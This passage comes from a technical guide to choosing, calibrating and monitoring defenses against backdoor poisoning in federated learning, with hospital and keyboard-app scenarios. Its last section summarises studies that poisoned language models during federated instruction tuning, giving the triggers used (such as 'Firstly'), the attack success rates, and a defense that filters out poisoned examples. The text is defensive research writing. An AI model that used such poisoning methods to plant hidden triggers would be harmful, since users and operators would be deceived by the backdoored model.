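Results for competing methods can be just as unreliable. Abacha and colleagues (FedSurrogate) and Zhang and colleagues (FedDAB) both tested AlignIns on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Against a fixed trigger, the ASR was 88% in the FedSurrogate paper and 3% in the FedDAB paper. Against Neurotoxin, it was 93% and 3%. The FedDAB test used less uneven data, which should help AlignIns, but it also had more attackers. For Multi-Krum, the FedDAB paper reports a much higher ASR than other studies, almost 100% against a fixed trigger compared with 8% to 12% in the three studies described earlier. When tests of the same method differ this much, a lead of one or two percentage points in a designer's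 own table is nearly meaningless.

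## Choosing and running a defense

Published results for the same rule conflict too much to base the choice of a defense on them, so operators have to test candidates on clients like their own. Before testing, they can narrow the list by considering what information the server can access, whether it has clean reference data, how many clients take part in each round, and how much honest clients' updates differ.

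### What the server can see

Under secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients' updates to one weight are 2, 3 and −1. After masking, the server might receive 112, −22 and −86. The masks cancel in the sum, which is still 4.

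Most robust rules need more than the sum of the clients' updates. Updates of 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum as updates of 0, 0 and 3, but the median is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Krum needs the distances between updates, FLAME needs the angles between them, and FLTrust needs the angle between each update and the server's own. The server can't work out any of these from the sum alone, or trace a suspicious change to a client.

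Switching off secure aggregation would make these rules usable again, but the server could then read every update. In *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) advises operators not to assume that the exchanged parameters are anonymous without a thorough technical and legal analysis.

Norm clipping is the easiest defense to combine with secure aggregation. Clients have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, and these proofs have become more practical. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a protocol that checks the proofs and computes the sum in three exchanges of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients in the best earlier system. Malicious clients can still send any update within the bound, but they can't exceed it or stop the round by cheating. RoFL, an earlier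 system, has to abort when it detects cheating. EIFFeL, also earlier, can check conditions other than length, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which may be acceptable for ten hospitals but not for thousands of phones.

The other options have larger drawbacks. RFA approximates the geometric median with a few secure sums, but it relies on clients to compute their weights honestly. The server could run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. As with bucketing, one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average, and smaller groups give each client less privacy. Wang, Charles and colleagues mention a design in which two servers that don't collude compute a robust rule together, but Ma and colleagues argue that organisations can rarely set up truly separate servers.

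Google has replaced secure aggregation with secure hardware for its Gboard keyboard. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how phones upload encrypted training examples that only approved programs inside the hardware can decrypt. Their experiments measure speed, accuracy and privacy, not resistance to poisoning. But the design should prevent scaled updates, because phones no longer compute their own updates and an attacker can only send poisoned examples. A program inside the hardware could in principle run a filter such as FLAME, but it should release only anonymised results, so the operator might never learn which phones the filter rejected.

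### Narrowing the choice

FLTrust is an option only if the server has clean examples of every kind of data honest clients hold. An incomplete set is still useful for testing the finished model.

The number of clients per round limits how many attackers a rule can tolerate. With ten clients, Bulyan tolerates one attacker and Krum three. If the server samples clients, the number of attackers also varies from round to round. Suppose 1% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 100 clients. On average one attacker takes part, but 26% of rounds have two or more, so $f=1$ is too low for them. Setting $f=5$ covers all but about one round in 1,900. However, if Multi-Krum then rejects five updates per round, at least four of them are honest in three-quarters of rounds.

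An operator can run a small trial to measure how much honest clients differ. Each client splits its data at random into two halves and trains a copy of the shared model on each half. The two updates differ only because of noise, while updates from different clients also differ because of their data. With the lengths used earlier for uneven data (0.5 for noise and 2 for the client-specific part), the average squared distance is 0.5 between two updates from one client and 8.5 between updates from different clients, a ratio of 17. On even data the ratio would be 1. The higher the ratio, the less a distance-based rule can achieve.

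| What the operator finds | First candidate to test |
|---|---|
| The server sees only sums | Norm clipping with proofs, plus noise |
| The server sees updates and has clean data that cover what clients hold | FLTrust |
| The server sees updates but has no clean data, and honest updates are similar | Multi-Krum or FLAME |
| The server sees updates but has no clean data, and honest updates differ a lot | Norm clipping, plus a filter that flags updates for review without rejecting them |

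The available software may narrow the choice further. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from academia. They list robust aggregation rules for only three. IBM FL has Krum, and Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source Flower have Krum and Bulyan. They suggest that other platforms omit such defenses because the defenses are complex, need a lot of computation or require extra infrastructure. Seven of the 14 offer secure aggregation. Norm clipping is probably easier to find than the survey suggests, because 12 platforms support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping updates and adding noise. An operator who wants FLTrust, FLAME or one of the newer methods will probably have to add it.

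### Calibrating on honest clients

The operator should run the chosen rule without any attack before testing it against one:

1. Recruit real clients that the operator trusts. If this isn't possible, use a dataset that is already divided by user. Besides FEMNIST and Sentiment140, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues list Shakespeare, in which each client is a character from a play.
2. Train with plain averaging while the rule scores every update but doesn't affect the model. For each client and round, record the update's length, its score and whether the rule would have rejected it.
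3. Set the thresholds from this record, leaving some clients out.
4. Train again with the rule switched on, which changes later updates, and check the rejections again, including those of the clients left out of step 3.
5. Fix the settings, then run the attacks from the test specification given earlier.

An average across clients can be misleading in step 3. Suppose 95 of 100 clients send updates of length 1 and five minority clients send updates of length 3. A clipping bound at the 90th percentile would be 1, which would leave the 95 updates unchanged but shorten the other five by two-thirds. The operator should look at each kind of client separately before setting the bound.

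An operator using a filter could require that it reject no honest client's updates in more than a fifth of rounds. Checking this takes a fairly long run, because a client with no rejections in ten rounds could still have a true rejection rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 rounds without a rejection, that upper limit is 10%.

The operator has to estimate $f$ from how hard it would be to take over a client, because the record contains no attackers. The operator can still use the record to see how many honest updates would be lost at each value of $f$.

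Testing attacks last keeps the operator from fitting the thresholds to a few known attacks. A real attacker may use a different attack, but future honest clients will probably resemble those in the record. If a test attack succeeds, the operator can use the record to check how many honest clients a stricter threshold would reject. If it would reject too many, the operator should try a different rule.

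### Ten hospitals that join every round

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to read X-rays, and one of them treats only children. The same ten take part in every round, and the coordinator knows who they are and can read their updates.

Automatic filters are a poor fit for this group. If Multi-Krum keeps nine updates, it rejects one hospital's update in every round even when all ten hospitals are honest, and it may reject the children's hospital every time. FLAME could reject up to four hospitals' updates per round.

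Norm clipping with equal weights is a safer starting point. But with a bound of $M$, a malicious hospital could move the model by up to $10M$ over 100 rounds if nothing counteracted its updates, so the coordinator should also run a filter that flags suspicious hospitals for review. Because the same hospitals take part in every round, the filter can use each hospital's history.

With so few clients, the coordinator can also measure how excluding each one would affect accuracy. It builds ten extra versions of the model, each without one hospital's update, and every hospital tests them on patients whose data it didn't use for training. If leaving out the children's hospital mainly lowers accuracy on children, its updates supply something the others lack, but this test can't rule out that a hospital has planted a backdoor.

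The hospitals could also build a root dataset together, which would make FLTrust an option. If each supplied 50 images it had permission to share, the server would have 500 images covering every site. A second hospital should check each label, since a malicious member could otherwise poison the dataset.

### A keyboard app that samples 100 phones

Suppose a keyboard app has 50,000 phones and samples 100 of them in each of 2,000 rounds. Each phone takes part four times on average, which is too few to build a useful history. Avent and colleagues note that phone systems generally don't use client identifiers. What people type is private, so the operator will probably need secure aggregation, which leaves clipping and noise as the main defense.

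If 1% of the phones are malicious, about one takes part in each round. Over 2,000 rounds, the malicious phones could move the model by about $20M$ if honest training didn't oppose them. If 0.1% were malicious, they could move it by about $2M$. Making phones harder to take over, or checking that updates come from a genuine copy of the app, may therefore help as much as changing the aggregation rule.

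Limiting how often each phone takes part also helps, because it would keep an attacker from using the same phone in round after round. Gboard's previous system let a phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours, to protect privacy.

Real systems sample clients less randomly than most simulations do. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's previous system trained a Japanese model with 6,500 phones per round for 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could exploit this by keeping its phones plugged in and online. If 1% of available phones were malicious and all of them contributed, while honest phones contributed at the average rate of 24%, about 4% of contributors would be malicious.

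The operator can't follow individual phones, but it can compare groups, such as speakers of different dialects. If 2% of phones belong to speakers of a minority dialect, 50 rounds would produce about 100 updates from them, enough to tell whether clipping shortens 10% or 30% of the group's updates. The phones can also report these counts through secure aggregation, which would add up how many updates each group sent and how many were shortened.

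### Monitoring and review

Once the system is live, a change in a client's rejection rate is often more informative than the rate itself. A hospital whose updates the filter has rejected in half of all rounds from the start probably has unusual data. If another hospital's rate jumps from 5% to 50% in one week, something has changed, such as a scanner, the software or who controls the client.

The server often can't tell whether an unusual update is an attack or has an innocent cause. In *Data pipeline challenges of privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US standards institute NIST, two prize-winning researchers point out that sites may prepare their data inconsistently, which can cause unexpected failures. Silently excluding a client would hide such a fault from the people who could fix it.

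When a hospital consortium flags a member, it should explain the general reason and ask what changed. It should keep the exact scores private, since an attacker could use them to tune its next update. Until the flag is resolved, the server can reduce the member's weight in the aggregate. Someone from another hospital could check a sample of the member's labels on site, so that no records have to leave.

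Members may also want evidence that the coordinator applied the agreed rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that the server compared the updates correctly and rejected those that missed the threshold. The proofs hide which clients the server rejected and how many. This protects privacy, but a rejected client would need private notice before it could appeal.

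Operators should also check the finished model. *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025) describes a method in which selected clients compare the new model's error rates with those of earlier models, and the server can reject the new model if errors rise unusually. As with any test set, this reveals a backdoor only if the selected clients' data include inputs that trigger it. Operators should keep earlier versions of the model and release new ones to a few users first, so they can undo an update if someone finds a backdoor later.

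Clients can also train the finished model a little further on their own clean data. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), this gradually weakened a backdoor that the server had inserted into a question-answering model. The trigger depended on the meaning of the question. The result may not extend to triggers made of rare words, which the paper contrasts with this kind.

### Poisoned examples spread over honest clients

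All the defenses so far assume that most clients' updates are free of the backdoor. This assumption can fail even if every client is honest, because clients may collect poisoned examples without knowing it. Ten hospitals might buy labelled images from the same supplier, or companies might train language models on text that anyone can post online.

Filtering clients can't solve this problem. In the earlier notation, if every client holds the same share of poisoned examples, each update contains the same backdoor shift $b$. The difference between two clients' updates is then

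$$(g+h_i+e_i+b)-(g+h_j+e_j+b)=(h_i-h_j)+(e_i-e_j)$$

The backdoor cancels out of the differences between updates, so no threshold on the distance between them can detect it. RLR also fails, because all clients push the affected weights in the same direction.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested this on language models. In instruction tuning, clients train a model on questions and answers to teach it to follow requests. The researchers poisoned some of the data of ten honest clients, using triggers that included the ordinary word "Firstly" and a set of nonsense tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 70% when 2% of every client's examples were poisoned, and was close to 95% at 6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell.

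They also varied how many clients held poisoned data, with 10% of each affected client's examples poisoned. Without a defense, the ASR rose from below 1% with one affected client to over 60% with four. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses the frequency patterns in updates, kept the ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, but both failed beyond that point. So aggregation rules can still help when the poison reaches only a minority of clients, at least when the clients' data are otherwise similar, as they were in these tests.

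An overlapping group of researchers designed a defense that removes individual examples instead of clients. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, run it once, before training starts:

1. Each client computes the gradient that each of its examples would produce in a small part of the model. It then converts these gradients into frequency patterns, in which poisoned examples tend to stand out because they all teach the model the same answer.
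2. The client groups its examples by these patterns and sends the server only the centre of the largest group.
3. The server groups the clients' centres and computes a common centre from the largest group.
4. Each client adds the common centre to its own data, groups everything again and trains only on the examples that fall into the same group as the centre.

The common centre helps clients whose data are mostly poisoned, since they would otherwise mistake the poison for normal data.

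In the main tests, 25 clients each had 10% poisoned examples, which taught the model to add a malicious link to its answers. With nonsense tokens as the trigger on the WebQA dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98% without a defense and 97% with Krum, the median or trimmed mean. These rules did much better in a few other cases. For example, all three kept the ASR below 20% on the NQ dataset when the trigger was based on writing style. ProtegoFed reduced the ASR to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and also when the share of poisoned examples varied between clients from 0% to 40%.

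Removing examples can still harm honest clients. When no data was poisoned, the method reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. In the hardest of the main tests, it found 92% of the poisoned examples, but judging by the published scores, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. If those clean examples are mostly rare ones, minority clients are harmed the most, so an operator should record whose examples the filter removes, as with rejected updates.

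The method fails when most examples on every client are poisoned. It also relies on clients to filter their own data, and a malicious client can skip that step. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a defense that filters clients' updates. The operator would still have to calibrate that defense on honest clients.
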